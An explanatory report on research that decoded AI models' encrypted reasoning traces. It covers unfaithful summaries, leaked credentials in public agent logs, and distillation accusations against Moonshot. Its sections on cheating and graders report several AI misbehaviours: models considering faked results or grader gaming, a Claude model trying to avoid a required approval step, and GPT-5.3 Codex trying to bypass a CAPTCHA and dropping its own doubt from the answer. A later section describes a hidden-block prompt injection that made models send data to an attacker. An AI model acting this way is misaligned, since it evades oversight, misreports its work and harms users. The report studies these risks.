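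The summary that Anthropic returned for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an orderly derivation, from the law of cosines to a pair of right-angled triangles and then to a set of coordinates. The summary is in the first person, although a different model writes it. In the trace that Panfilov and colleagues recovered, the model begins with "This is a known AIME problem. Answer 60" and only then starts on the geometry.

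Someone who read only the summary would think that Opus 4.8 had worked out the answer, when it had at least partly remembered it. That matters to anyone using the problem to measure the model's mathematical ability, because a model trained on the answer may do much worse on a new problem.

The team calls this a post-hoc rationalisation, meaning a justification a model produces for an answer it already has. The excerpt does not fully fit that label. After giving 60, Opus 4.8 dates the problem to 2019, tries to recall the full solution, fails, and writes "Let me actually compute." It may have needed the geometry to check whether its memory was right.

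*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a faithful trace as one in which information passes from the question to the trace and from the trace to the answer. In a rationalisation, information passes directly from the question to the answer, and the trace can look correct without having influenced the answer. One way to tell the two apart is to measure how strongly the answer depends on the words of the question and how strongly it depends on those of the trace. This method uses gradients, which a researcher can calculate only with access to the model's internals, so nobody outside Anthropic can apply it to Opus 4.8, however good their copy of the trace.

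Even a perfect copy of a model's reasoning trace may not show how the model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put a hint in the question, and the models often used the hint without mentioning it in their traces. It also covers work in which models kept producing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. But traces tend to be more faithful when the model needs them to get the answer, as it probably does on a difficult programming problem. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) raises the same doubt about traces but still describes readable ones as a boon to safety research.

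How often summaries mislead is unknown. Panfilov and colleagues mention a "considerable number" of unfaithful ones, but they found these while reading traces for other reasons and give no count. A summary a fifth as long as the trace has to leave out most of it, so omission alone doesn't make it misleading. But in the pentagon example, the summary left out the sentence that most changes how a reader would understand the rest.

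The team also gave the pentagon problem to two other models. GPT-5.6 Sol set up coordinates, put the smallest total at about 71 (it is 70.9) and then looked for an exact form. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed a long, wrong line of reasoning.

Customers had complained about summaries before the paper came out. In June, patrick (2026), in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, described searching the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no text. The "thinking" that Claude Code can display is a summary, and patrick warned readers to remember this before promising anyone an audit trail. Anthropic's documentation discloses this in language that the post calls "awfully indirect". The complaint was about lost detail. Without decoded traces, customers could not tell whether the summaries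 also misrepresented the reasoning.

### Reasoning that is hard to read

Many of the GPT traces would be hard to follow even with full access. In one test, Panfilov and colleagues asked GPT-5 to think in depth about an obscure technical topic and reply only "Ready". The trace consists of clipped notes with repeated words and little grammar, such as "Need actually do private reasoning, but not reveal." The recovered text was the same length as the reasoning trace that was billed.

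The public logs contain stranger examples. A GPT-5.5 trace about building a web page is in shorthand that a programmer could follow, but a GPT-5 trace about repairing a faulty operating system is barely English in places. Sentences break off, and words like "marinade", "overshadow" and "illusions" appear where they make no sense. The phrases "Time soared" and "Stop meltdown" appear among valid calculations of memory addresses.

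Readers can still follow part of the argument. GPT-5 suspects that the start-up code is erasing the program's stored text, checks the addresses and finds that it isn't. Later, it still plans more than once to tell the user that the erasure is the cause. The team prints the trace as an example of illegibility but doesn't include the answer the user received, so it isn't clear whether GPT-5 went through with the plan.

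The team says that compressed text of this kind is widespread in GPT traces and seems less common in Claude and Gemini ones, but again gives no figures. A different decoder model wrote out each company's traces, which might explain some of the difference. The decoders are unlikely to explain all of it, because Schoen and colleagues reported similar oddities in 2025, before OpenAI's decoder model existed. A model inventing a trace would also be more likely to write readable text than compressed text.

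Panfilov and colleagues sometimes call this reasoning "obfuscated", but the examples don't show that the model is trying to hide anything. OpenAI has said it avoids training traces to please readers, and bad grammar is a natural result if nothing in training rewards good grammar. The effect on someone watching for misbehaviour is much the same whether or not the model intends it. Customers who see only a fluent summary of such a trace can't tell what the original looks like.

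Some recovered traces were in Chinese, Russian or Japanese. The team couldn't tell whether the source model had reasoned in that language or the decoder model had introduced it. In each case the user's conversation was in the same language, which may explain the match. The traces are mostly routine notes on programming work.

### Traces about cheating and graders

To find examples of scheming, the team searched the decoded logs for the word "cheat". They published five excerpts that they describe as apparent instances of scheming or considering it.

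| Model | Task | Idea in the trace | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a quantum program that factors 15 | Return 3 and 5 whatever the program measures | It wrote a real analysis with 3 and 5 as a fallback, and mentioned the fallback in its answer |
| GPT-5 Codex | Make an operating system use several processors | Claim to have done so while still using one | It noted that the user might test this, and began planning a real version |
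| Claude Opus 4.7 | Design a circuit that works for any 32-bit number | Handle only the smaller numbers | It decided to handle them all, since the tests probably included large ones |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Write a program that battles others in a simulated computer | Reorder the instructions to save space | It tried another design |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Convert documents with a script that needs a person's approval | Run the script in the background to avoid asking | It found that this needed approval too, and left the conversion for a person to do |

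None of these excerpts shows a model fully carrying out the idea, though GPT-5.2 came close. In the battle program, "cheat" means a neat trick that would have deceived nobody. A keyword search picks up harmless uses like this one and misses schemes described in other words. It also works poorly on illegible traces. Panfilov and colleagues think reliable detection would require a monitor trained on the model's own vocabulary and style.

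The team doesn't report how many of the decoded blocks contain the word "cheat", or how many of those it rejected before choosing these five excerpts, so the excerpts don't show how common such reasoning is.

The team says the excerpts come from real user sessions and calls its appendix the first fully independent report of such behaviour outside evaluations. But some of the tasks look a lot like evaluations. The battle program had to win at least 75 of 100 rounds against each of three opponents and 33 against each of two more, and GPT-5.2 wrote at length about what a "verifier" might check. Tasks with a pass mark give a model more reason to think about graders than ordinary work does, so even a proper count of this behaviour in these logs might not apply to everyday use.

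In a longer example, the model did act on its idea. A user gave GPT-5.3 Codex a mathematical puzzle and nothing else. The model failed to solve it and searched the web for a solution. Some 200 steps later, it found that the website hosting the puzzle would check answers. It spent about ten turns trying to get past the site's CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, so it could submit guesses. When that failed, it returned to the mathematics and eventually answered 6725.

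Nobody had asked GPT-5.3 Codex to attack a website, but it had standing instructions to work around obstacles and never ask the user for approval, so whoever wrote them shares the responsibility. The team describes the final answer, 6725, as a valid solution. In the trace, the model wrote that its search was "Not proof" that no smaller number would work, but the published answer omits that doubt.

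### What the models wrote about their own alignment

The team got its last examples by asking Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 whether they were misaligned, meaning that their goals or values differed from the ones people intended.

Opus 4.8 produced a long trace that includes a complete draft of its answer. It listed honesty and avoiding harm among its apparent values, and rejected a flat denial because a misaligned model would give one too. It settled on "probably not, held humbly". Much of the trace concerns presentation, such as whether the draft would seem evasive or falsely modest. The trace is useful evidence of how the model prepares an answer to a delicate question, but very weak evidence that the model is aligned. Opus 4.8 made the second point itself when it recommended outside testing over its own report.

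GPT-5 first went over what its policies allowed. It noted that it should not claim to be conscious or have values, planned a short answer about the known failings of AI models, and wrote several times that it must not reveal its chain of thought.

The GPT-5 trace also refers to a "Desired oververbosity" of 3, apparently an instruction about answer length that does not appear in the published question. It may have come from a setting in the team's request, or OpenAI's servers may have added it, which would count against Green's conclusion that the company gives API customers' models no hidden instructions. The decoder model could also have made it up, and the length test would not catch this because such a short phrase is well within the 5% it allows.

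## What did the weakness expose users to?

The weakness was most dangerous to developers who had posted session logs online without removing the encrypted blocks. A coding agent's reasoning trace may repeat anything the agent reads, including files, settings and messages, and a stranger could have that trace decoded. Panfilov and colleagues decoded such traces on a large scale to find out how much private material people had unknowingly published.

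### Why the blocks were in public logs

Some logs are public on purpose. PostTrainBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can train language models, publishes raw sessions so that outsiders can reproduce its results.

The blocks stay in a log unless someone removes them, and they build up quickly. In *AIの思考ログは、暗号化されているから安全ではなかった*, the Japanese developer jqit_suwa counted 5,419 blocks, totaling 19.6 MB of unreadable text, in a personal collection of Claude Code logs.

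Developers can't search the blocks for secrets, and neither can the filters companies use to catch outgoing confidential data, as TechTalks points out. A developer can only keep a block or delete it whole.

### How the scan worked

The team collected 6,708 sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face that still had their reasoning blocks. They used a decoder model to write out all 315,320 blocks, about 47 per session. The team describes the sessions as coming from Claude, GPT and Gemini models, but 237,209 of the blocks are from GPT and the other 78,111 are from Claude, so the scan provides no evidence about Gemini users.

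There were too many traces to read by hand, so the team had a language model label them in two stages. In the first, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed and categorized anything in a trace that might be sensitive. The team wanted this stage to miss as little as possible, so it accepted many false alarms. Haiku flagged 27,165 blocks (8.6%) and listed 76,778 items, including dummy keys made of repeated x's and setting names with no value attached.

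The second stage checked whether each item's form looked real. An API key, for example, had to contain a random-looking string of characters, so one that listed the alphabet in order failed. The team then merged duplicates and set aside benchmark sessions, in which agents work on standard test tasks that often contain invented personal details.

Haiku listed 1,235 passwords, and the second stage kept 330. Removing repeats left 72 different passwords, 33 of which came from outside the benchmark sessions.

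### How common the leaks were

At least one sensitive item turned up in 1,028 blocks, or 0.3% of the total, and in 328 sessions, or 4.9%. The session rate is higher because one sensitive block is enough for a session to count as affected. Suppose a session has 47 blocks and one of them mentions a password. Only about 2% of the blocks are sensitive, but anyone who downloads the log gets the password. People normally publish whole sessions, so the session rate is more useful to someone deciding whether to share a log.

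The 1,028 sensitive blocks were also concentrated, with about three in each affected session, probably because an agent that needs a password for one step often needs it again for the next. If each block had come from a different session, about 15% of the sessions would have been affected.

Both rates appear to include the benchmark sessions, so neither is a rate for ordinary users. From genuine user sessions alone, the team recovered:

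- 62 API keys
- 33 passwords
- 24 access tokens, which let software act for a user who has already logged in
- 7 private keys, which can unlock servers or sign software
- 30 personal email addresses

The same sessions contained 130 names and 36 postal addresses, but no payment cards.

The published excerpts show how such details get into a trace during routine work. GPT-5 Codex reviewed database passwords from earlier in a session because it was about to put them in a settings file. GPT-5.1 Codex Max worked through how to quote a database password with awkward punctuation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recalculated commissions on hair appointments, with a person's name beside each one. The person who posted the log was at risk, and so were the people named in it, who had probably never heard of it.

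### Reconciling the totals

Reports on the paper give several totals because the team counted different things. The table shows the number of distinct items, and its subtotals are sums of the categories in the paper's appendix.

| Kind of item | All sessions | Genuine user sessions | Genuine sessions, in the reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
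| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

The 367 personal items and 182 credentials reported in the paper's abstract include items from benchmark sessions. Some of those items belong to invented people, and all nine payment cards in the scan came from benchmark sessions. The paper's total of 912 also includes items from these sessions but leaves out the 29 items in the "other" category. The total for genuine sessions is 704.

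Half of the 704 items are technical identifiers, and 279 are the locations of files or code repositories. A file location can reveal a user's name or a client's project, but it doesn't let anyone into an account, so it would be wrong to describe all the items as stolen secrets.

The 704 items include file locations, even though the instructions for the second stage list those as not sensitive. This is probably because another instruction told the model to accept a whole group of items if any one of them was real, so a harmless file location could pass if it was grouped with a real password. The 126 credentials are therefore a better measure of serious exposure than the 704 items.

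### How removing secrets can copy them

Panfilov and colleagues found that sensitive details often entered a trace when a user asked the agent to remove them. They call this a recurring trigger but don't say how many cases they saw.

To remove API keys from a project, an agent first rereads the files or the conversation to find them, and it may list them in its trace. When it then tells the user that the project is clean, that may be true of the files, but the session log now has a new block containing the list. In the paper's example, GPT-5.2 Codex wrote out the API keys it had to remove while preparing a repository for publication on GitHub.

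In another excerpt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same mistake while trying to be careful with an API key that a user had pasted into the chat. It copied the key into its trace, along with a reminder not to repeat it in the reply and a plan to warn the user. Training a model to keep secrets out of its answers doesn't necessarily keep them out of its traces.

A user who asks an agent to remove the keys from a session and then publishes it may therefore be worse off than one who deletes them by hand, because the log looks safer but one of its blocks may hold all the keys together.

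### The items missing from the visible log

Of the 704 items in genuine sessions, 640 were also in the readable text, including 110 of the 126 credentials. Anyone could have found these without decoding anything. Their owners had published them in plain text and would have been exposed even if the encryption had worked.

Only 16 of the other 64 items were credentials (11 API keys, three access tokens and two passwords), although TechTalks describes all 64 that way. The largest group was 24 file or repository locations. Some of these may not have been hidden, since a model can put together a full location from a folder and a file name that appear separately in the log.

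The team has two possible explanations for the items missing from the visible text, but can't tell how many items each accounts for. Some users may have removed the items before posting the conversation, a sensible precaution that failed because the block still contained them. Other items may have come from the model's memory, which can carry notes over from earlier sessions. Those users may never have known the items were part of the conversation, and rereading it before posting would not have helped.

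The team argues that the small share of hidden items, about 9%, is not the main concern, because the blocks would still have contained all 62 API keys even if every user had cleaned the visible text perfectly. This is a fair description of the danger, but it mostly hadn't happened in these logs, where the weakness added at most 16 credentials to the 110 that people had already published openly.

### What the scan can establish

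The scan is good evidence that blocks in public logs contained private material, but its counts are less certain. Panfilov and colleagues give no error rate for either stage of the labelling, and they deleted the recovered secrets after counting them, so nobody can check the labels.

Some errors would make the totals too high. The second stage judged items by their form and treated doubtful cases as real, so a convincing fake key could pass. It also ignored statements in the trace that a key had expired or that its owner had cancelled it. TechTalks calls the recovered keys "live", and the account by Panfilov and colleagues on Snyk's site uses the same word for a database address, but neither describes a test of whether the credentials still worked. Leaving out that test was reasonable, because it would have meant breaking into strangers' accounts. Without it, the number of usable credentials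 is unknown.

Other errors would make the totals too low. The second stage covered only 6,950 of the 27,165 flagged blocks, and the team doesn't explain what happened to the rest. Of the blocks covered, 1,028, or about 15%, contained real sensitive information. At that rate, the rest would have added roughly 3,000 more, or fewer if the team chose the most promising blocks to check. Excluding the benchmark sessions may also have removed real secrets belonging to the people running the benchmarks.

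The team could partly check its method using ClawBench, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks on websites for the same invented person, whose details are public. The team decoded 75 runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and 81 by GPT-5.5. Both models' traces contained the person's name, street address and email address, which supports the decoding. A password or session token appeared only in Opus 4.7's traces. The two models may have worked through the tasks differently and seen different details, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is less likely to include such credentials in its reasoning.

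The choice of logs limits the results more than the labelling does. The team searched for public sessions that still had their blocks, but didn't try to find them all. People who publish sessions may avoid confidential projects or clean their logs first, so the 4.9% can't be applied to agent sessions in general. Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more secrets, since agents inside companies work with real customer data and running systems. That seems likely, but they didn't test it, and an attacker would first have to obtain those logs.

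A later break-in shows what an attacker can do with a few secrets from private logs. In November 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in *An update on our recent security incident* that an attacker had copied a collection of stored coding-agent sessions. Cursor had shared the sessions with Fireworks, an outside supplier, and Fireworks exposed the access key. A few of the sessions still contained credentials, which the attacker used to reach some of Cursor's internal tools, customer support records and archived source code.

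The attacker then used another stolen credential to put a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension where Cursor's users would download it. It was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 people may have received it. Cursor says fewer than 0.01% of its customers had API credentials exposed in the stored sessions. It doesn't mention encrypted blocks, so those credentials were probably in ordinary readable text, but a credential from a decoded block would have been just as useful to the attacker.

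### Two further risks

A block in a shared session could also hide a harmful instruction for the model of anyone who resumed the session. In one test by Panfilov and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol received such a block with an ordinary request for a script to edit a presentation. The script it wrote also uploaded the presentation to an outside server. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 continued a long research run and kept sending its notes to the attacker. The instruction did not appear in the readable conversation, but a careful user could have spotted the upload in the script. The team showed that the attack was possible but gave no success rate.

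A filter that checks only answers will miss dangerous details that appear only in the trace. In the team's example, Claude Opus 4.8 gave car makers harmless advice on preventing theft, while its trace discussed how thieves steal cars. The attacker here is the customer who asked the question, so they don't need anyone else's log. One example on a fairly mild subject doesn't show how often traces contain seriously dangerous information, or how much that information would add to what a person could find elsewhere.

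### What people who publish logs should do

The safest course is to delete every reasoning block before sharing a log. In their paper, Panfilov and colleagues recommend this whenever the agent had access to anything secret or private. In their account on Snyk's site, they drop that condition and say that removing the blocks entirely is the only remedy. The stricter rule is also easier to follow, because few people know everything an agent has read during a long session.

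Once the blocks are deleted, anyone who continues the session does so without the model's earlier reasoning. The messages, commands and results remain, which is enough for most readers. A developer who expects to resume the work can keep a private copy with the blocks intact.

The visible text also needs cleaning, since it held most of the credentials found in the scan. Using an ordinary search tool after the session has ended is better than asking the agent to clean the text in the same session. The team also advises against keeping raw logs in shared workspaces or code repositories, even if the readable text is clean.

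Anyone who has published a log with its blocks should take it down, but that won't remove copies that other people have made. Deleting a file from a code repository usually leaves older versions in the history. A provider can make old blocks unreadable by retiring the encryption key, but this doesn't help if someone has already decoded them.

The owner should cancel and replace every credential the agent could have seen, including those in files it opened. The owner need not wait for signs of misuse, because searching public repositories for keys is easy to automate. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* that OpenAI's models did this.

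## Was the weakness used to copy models?

Someone was using a very similar method on OpenAI's models in July 2026, before the August paper came out. OpenAI reported the campaign on 30 September and linked part of it to Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. It is not publicly known how much reasoning the operators obtained, or whether anyone trained a model on it. Separately, Panfilov and colleagues found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reacted strongly to a few words of Claude's reasoning, but they don't present this as proof of copying.

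### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

A student model learns by predicting text that a teacher model wrote. At each point in an example, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one the teacher wrote.

In the factoring problem, a competitor who has only the question and the final answer can train the student on 8139881 followed by 5003. This makes the student more likely to answer 5003 to that question, but it helps little with other numbers because the example doesn't show how to get from 8139881 to 5003. The trace adds the teacher's attempted divisions, a procedure the student can reuse on other numbers.

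For a question *q*, trace *t* and answer *a*, a student trained on answers alone has to learn P(*a* | *q*), the probability of the answer given only the question. A student trained on traces learns P(*t* | *q*) and P(*a* | *q*, *t*), and P(*t* | *q*) breaks down into one small prediction for every token of the trace. Getting from 8139881 to 5003 directly takes a lot of arithmetic in a single step, but once the trace has found the factor 1627, it takes only one division, or none if the trace already includes the result.

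Panfilov and colleagues describe the trace as a much denser training signal than the answer, because an answer shows only the end of the teacher's work. In Google's puzzle about who lives in which house, adding the reasoning would give a student model almost three times as much text to imitate as the answer alone. The extra text can also include mistakes and how the model noticed them, which a finished answer usually leaves out. Panfilov and colleagues cite research in which training on reasoning led the student to produce correct solutions that it had previously been unlikely to produce.

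Answers are still worth copying because they often contain a worked explanation. Panfilov and colleagues accept that a competitor can learn a good deal from them without seeing any hidden reasoning. Hidden reasoning is also not always better to train on. When Claude Opus 4.8 solved the pentagon problem, its reasoning began with the answer, 60, recalled from memory. A student model trained to imitate this could learn to state answers it has neither memorized nor worked out. The tidier summary at least contained some geometry.

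### How much the reasoning adds

One experiment cited by Panfilov and colleagues measured the gain. Zhang and colleagues sent 10,000 questions from a public collection to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, and received the usual answers and reasoning summaries. They trained a second model to write a long reasoning trace that could have led to each answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on these reconstructed traces and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

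The student solved 342 problems (68.4%) when it learned from answers alone and 380 (76.0%) when it also learned from the reconstructed reasoning.

The reconstructions were approximations, and GPT-5.4 mini may have reached its answers differently. The result therefore shows the value of imitating plausible steps, not the value of the model's actual steps. It also means that hiding the trace gives incomplete protection, since a competitor can make a useful substitute from the text that the API returns openly. But the student was a small model with a lot of room to improve. A company whose models already reason well might gain less, though the experiment didn't test that.

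In November, OpenAI compared students given exact traces with students given summaries. According to O'Shei, the company trained them on coding and defensive security work, first by having them imitate examples and then with a little reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The students given exact traces did better, but O'Shei reports no scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The scores matter because OpenAI published the comparison as part of its case for protecting traces. Still, the result is what one would expect, since a summary is much shorter than the trace and can misdescribe it.

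Zhang and colleagues found that reconstructions beat answers alone, and OpenAI found that exact traces beat summaries. Neither experiment measured how much better exact traces are than reconstructions, which is the advantage the weakness offered a competitor who could already make reconstructions.

Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 traces with Claude Haiku 4.5 would have cost about $720, or seven cents each, assuming 12,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per trace. The estimate excludes the cost of generating the reasoning with the stronger model. Someone who took blocks from public logs would have avoided that cost, because the people who ran those sessions had already paid it, but could not have chosen the tasks.

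### The July campaign against OpenAI

Johnson gives the fullest timeline of what OpenAI saw. The table sets it beside the dates of the researchers' work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July | OpenAI's first sighting of the activity, at a low level |
| Early July | Panfilov and colleagues test the three companies' APIs |
| 24–25 July | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users match what OpenAI calls an extraction pattern |
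| 28 July | The number of suspicious users reaches 15,000, and OpenAI says it has "fully disrupted" the operation |
| August | Outside researchers report a similar vulnerability to OpenAI |
| 10 August | Panfilov and colleagues publish their paper |
| 30 September | OpenAI publishes its account of the campaign |

The prompts sent on 24 and 25 July averaged four per user. An account that sends four odd requests in two days is easy to overlook, and a company would probably have to compare thousands of accounts to see that they were doing the same thing.

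The operators used a method close to the one in the paper. They replayed blocks in a new conversation and asked a model to transcribe them, but apparently didn't use the weaker decoder model that was central to the paper. If they wanted reasoning for training, they didn't need other people's blocks, because they could ask their own questions and collect the blocks returned.

OpenAI called the method "novel", which is only partly true. Getting a model to write out the contents reliably may have been new to the company in July, but Green had reported in May that OpenAI's servers accepted replayed blocks.

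### How much did the operators obtain?

Johnson's figures count prompts and users, not the traces the operators recovered. A prompt can match an extraction pattern and still fail. Panfilov and colleagues sometimes needed several attempts to decode one OpenAI block, and if the operators had the same trouble, 16,000 prompts could have produced far fewer than 16,000 traces. But the 16,000 figure covers only two days of a four-week campaign, and the number of suspicious users almost quadrupled over the next three days.

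Even a low success rate could have produced a useful collection of reasoning traces. Zhang and colleagues improved their student model with reasoning for 10,000 questions. The collection's usefulness would depend heavily on which questions the operators asked, since traces from difficult programming problems would help a competitor more than the same number from routine requests.

The campaign looks small beside earlier ones that American companies have reported. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. That total is a thousand times the number of prompts OpenAI counted on 24 and 25 July. But the two aren't directly comparable, because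 Anthropic's total covers conversations of many kinds over a longer period, while OpenAI counted attempts to extract hidden reasoning, which teaches a model more per example.

OpenAI described the activity only as "consistent with" adversarial distillation, its term for the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help build another. It could see people trying to extract reasoning through its own servers, but it couldn't see any training, which would have taken place on someone else's computers. The operators very likely wanted the reasoning traces for training, given the trouble they took to get them, but they might also have meant to sell them.

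### Could the researchers have been part of it?

Panfilov and colleagues were running tests in early July, at the same time as the first low-level activity that OpenAI noticed. Their tests were much the same as that activity, so a search of OpenAI's records for the pattern would probably have found them too. Johnson mentions the researchers separately, as people who reported a similar vulnerability, but doesn't say whether OpenAI excluded their traffic from its figures.

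The team decoded 237,209 GPT blocks from public logs, almost 15 times the number of prompts that OpenAI counted on the two busiest days. If OpenAI's counts included any traffic from this work, they could be too high.

The researchers' work could not explain the number of users, because eight people had no evident reason to operate 4,000 accounts, let alone 15,000. Some of the activity in early July may have come from Tübingen, but someone else was running most of the campaign in late July.

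The August paper can't have given the operators the idea, because OpenAI says it had stopped them almost two weeks before the paper appeared.

If the August report to OpenAI in Johnson's timeline was the one from Panfilov and colleagues, OpenAI had less than ten days' warning before publication, rather than up to five weeks. OpenAI was already fighting the campaign by then, which would help explain how it responded so quickly.

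### The link to Moonshot AI

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether the rest was related, so it did not blame Moonshot for all 15,000 suspicious users. There is also some doubt about the company's own role, because its managers may not have ordered or approved what these individuals did.

Johnson found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's post. When asked for more, OpenAI said it was withholding further information "for security reasons". The concern is reasonable, since an operator who learns which clue exposed them can avoid leaving it next time. But without that information, outsiders cannot verify the link.

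Anthropic said more about its methods when it made its accusations in February. It listed matching network addresses, details recorded with each request, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. It said accounts in the DeepSeek campaign had synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. These details let readers see what kind of evidence Anthropic relied on and consider how it might mislead, though they did not prove the company's case to outsiders.

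To attribute this sort of activity, a company has to work out which accounts belong together and then who is behind them. Shared payments and identical timing are good evidence that accounts are linked, but weak evidence of who runs them. That requires evidence pointing to an organisation, such as a network address it is known to use. OpenAI was confident that the accounts in the core cluster belonged together and that it knew who was behind them, but it wasn't sure even which of the remaining accounts were linked.

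The trade in accounts makes it harder to tell which accounts are connected and who is using them. According to Johnson, security experts at Google and elsewhere say that Chinese AI companies obtain thousands of accounts for models such as Claude and ChatGPT on black or grey markets. One reseller may supply several buyers, so accounts that look alike might belong to unrelated buyers. Using a reseller can also conceal a buyer's identity. This may be why OpenAI limited its claim to one cluster, though it hasn't said so.

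OpenAI competes with Moonshot, whose models are cheap or free to use, and it benefits if customers and governments see Kimi as a product of theft. The attribution may still be right. OpenAI has account and payment records that nobody else has, and a company that wanted only to damage a rival could have blamed Moonshot for the whole campaign. OpenAI's investigators probably believe the claim, but nobody outside the company has been able to check it.

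### What the accused have said

Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no reply from the company. The closest thing to an official answer is the Chinese government's response to an advisory about distillation from US security agencies, which named six Chinese companies, including Moonshot. According to eSecurity Planet, China's Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that the US allegations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral and widely used technique. OpenAI published its report three weeks later, so the ministry wasn't responding to the evidence in it.

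The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the complaint against Moonshot, which is about how it obtained the material. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives several examples of legitimate distillation. Black Forest Labs distilled its best image generator into smaller versions, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. OpenAI itself offers customers tools for it.

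Definitions of "adversarial distillation" also vary. OpenAI's covers any systematic and unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to build another model. CNAS's covers taking capabilities from US systems to develop models for a foreign adversary. An American start-up's extraction of Claude's reasoning would fit OpenAI's definition but not CNAS's.

Independent researchers questioned the distillation claims before either the August paper or OpenAI's report appeared. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), published on 23 July, described their objection that US officials had produced no evidence. Some said technical innovations in Kimi K3 could explain its quality instead, though a company can make real advances and also train on a competitor's outputs. The objection about evidence was fair in July, and OpenAI's September report only partly answered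 it, because the report added an accusation without the supporting data.

### How Kimi K3 responded to Claude's reasoning

Panfilov and colleagues approached the question from the other side. They looked at Kimi K3 itself for signs that it had learned from Claude.

The team reasoned that a model trained on Claude's traces, each followed by Claude's answer, might have learned to associate the two. Given the start of a Claude trace, it might then write a Claude-like answer. The team could test this on Kimi K3 because a researcher can write the first words of its reasoning and let the model continue. They supplied openings from Claude Opus 4.8 traces that they had decoded, and Kimi wrote the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer.

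One published example is a physics problem about four photons in a ring of seven connected optical cavities. The photons repel each other so strongly that no two can occupy the same cavity, and the task is to find the lowest possible energy. Opus 4.8 began its reasoning with a sentence restating this set-up, and began its answer with the heading "Setting Up the Problem".

Without any help, Kimi K3 opened its answer with a plain paragraph rather than a heading. When the team started Kimi's reasoning with the sentence from Opus, Kimi's answer began with the same heading as Claude's. The next two sentences were also almost the same, and named the same mathematical technique, the Jordan–Wigner transformation. The sentence the team supplied contained neither the heading nor the name of the technique.

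Some of the similarity comes from the physics. The technique is standard for this problem, and Kimi's unaided answer described the same approach without naming it. The heading and sentence order are harder to explain this way. Kimi also kept some of its own reasoning. Both runs included the observation that the formula in the question counts each link between neighbouring cavities twice, which doesn't appear in the published part of Opus's trace. In this example, the borrowed sentence affected Kimi's presentation more than its reasoning.

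The team repeated the test on more problems, using the first 1% of each Opus trace. In a 4,000-token trace, that would be 40 tokens, or a sentence or two. Kimi's answers moved closer to Claude's on 29 of 30 problems. On science and mathematics problems, the overlap between the two models' answers rose from 0.160 without the opening to 0.305 with it.

Chance can't explain 29 out of 30. If the opening made no difference, each answer would be as likely to move away from Claude's as towards it, and the probability of 29 or more of the 30 moving closer would be about one in 35 million. The team used two comparisons to narrow down the possible reasons for the opening's effect.

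The first comparison was with Kimi's own unaided answers. Two capable models solving the same problem will use many of the same terms and equations, so some overlap is expected even if neither has learned from the other. The 0.160 measures that ordinary similarity, and only the increase above it can be due to the opening.

The second comparison was with a control model, Inkling, which showed no change comparable to Kimi K3's. Language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given, so a Claude-like opening might push any model towards a Claude-like answer. Inkling's result suggests that this tendency was not the whole explanation and that Kimi K3 was unusually responsive to Claude's reasoning.

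### Why this doesn't establish distillation

Joachim Schaeffer, one of the paper's authors, told The Stack that "there's no proof, we just observed interesting model behavior, we only asked questions", but added that the results were consistent with distillation. The paper calls the analysis exploratory and describes decoded traces as a way to probe whether another model responds unusually strongly to them.

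This caution is justified, because the Inkling result rules out only the simplest alternative, that every model would react as Kimi did. Models differ in how readily they pick up a style from a few words, and Kimi may just do so more readily than Inkling. Starting Kimi's reasoning with words from a GPT or Gemini trace could test this. If its answers moved just as far towards those models' answers, the effect would have little to do with Claude in particular.

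Kimi could also have learned Claude's style without anyone at Moonshot extracting hidden reasoning. People post Claude's answers online, and a developer that trains on web pages will collect many of them, whether it means to or not. A model trained on enough of those answers might continue in Claude's style when given a problem stated in a Claude-like way.

If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Claude's reasoning, it could have obtained that reasoning without using encrypted blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full traces in plain text, so anyone could have collected them while that model was in use. Anthropic's February accusations also concerned methods that didn't depend on replaying blocks. A positive result for Kimi is therefore weak evidence that it learned from Claude's hidden traces, and even weaker evidence that the flaw disclosed in August was involved.

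The team similarly analyzed GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese developer, Z.ai. The Stack described it as implicated too. The same alternative explanations apply to this model.

OpenAI's report and the Kimi test both point to Moonshot, but they do not confirm each other. OpenAI reported who had tried to extract reasoning from its own models, based on records only it can see. Panfilov and colleagues measured how Moonshot's model reacted to reasoning from Anthropic's, and did not say who had obtained what. Moonshot could have extracted OpenAI's reasoning without training on Claude's, or the other way round.

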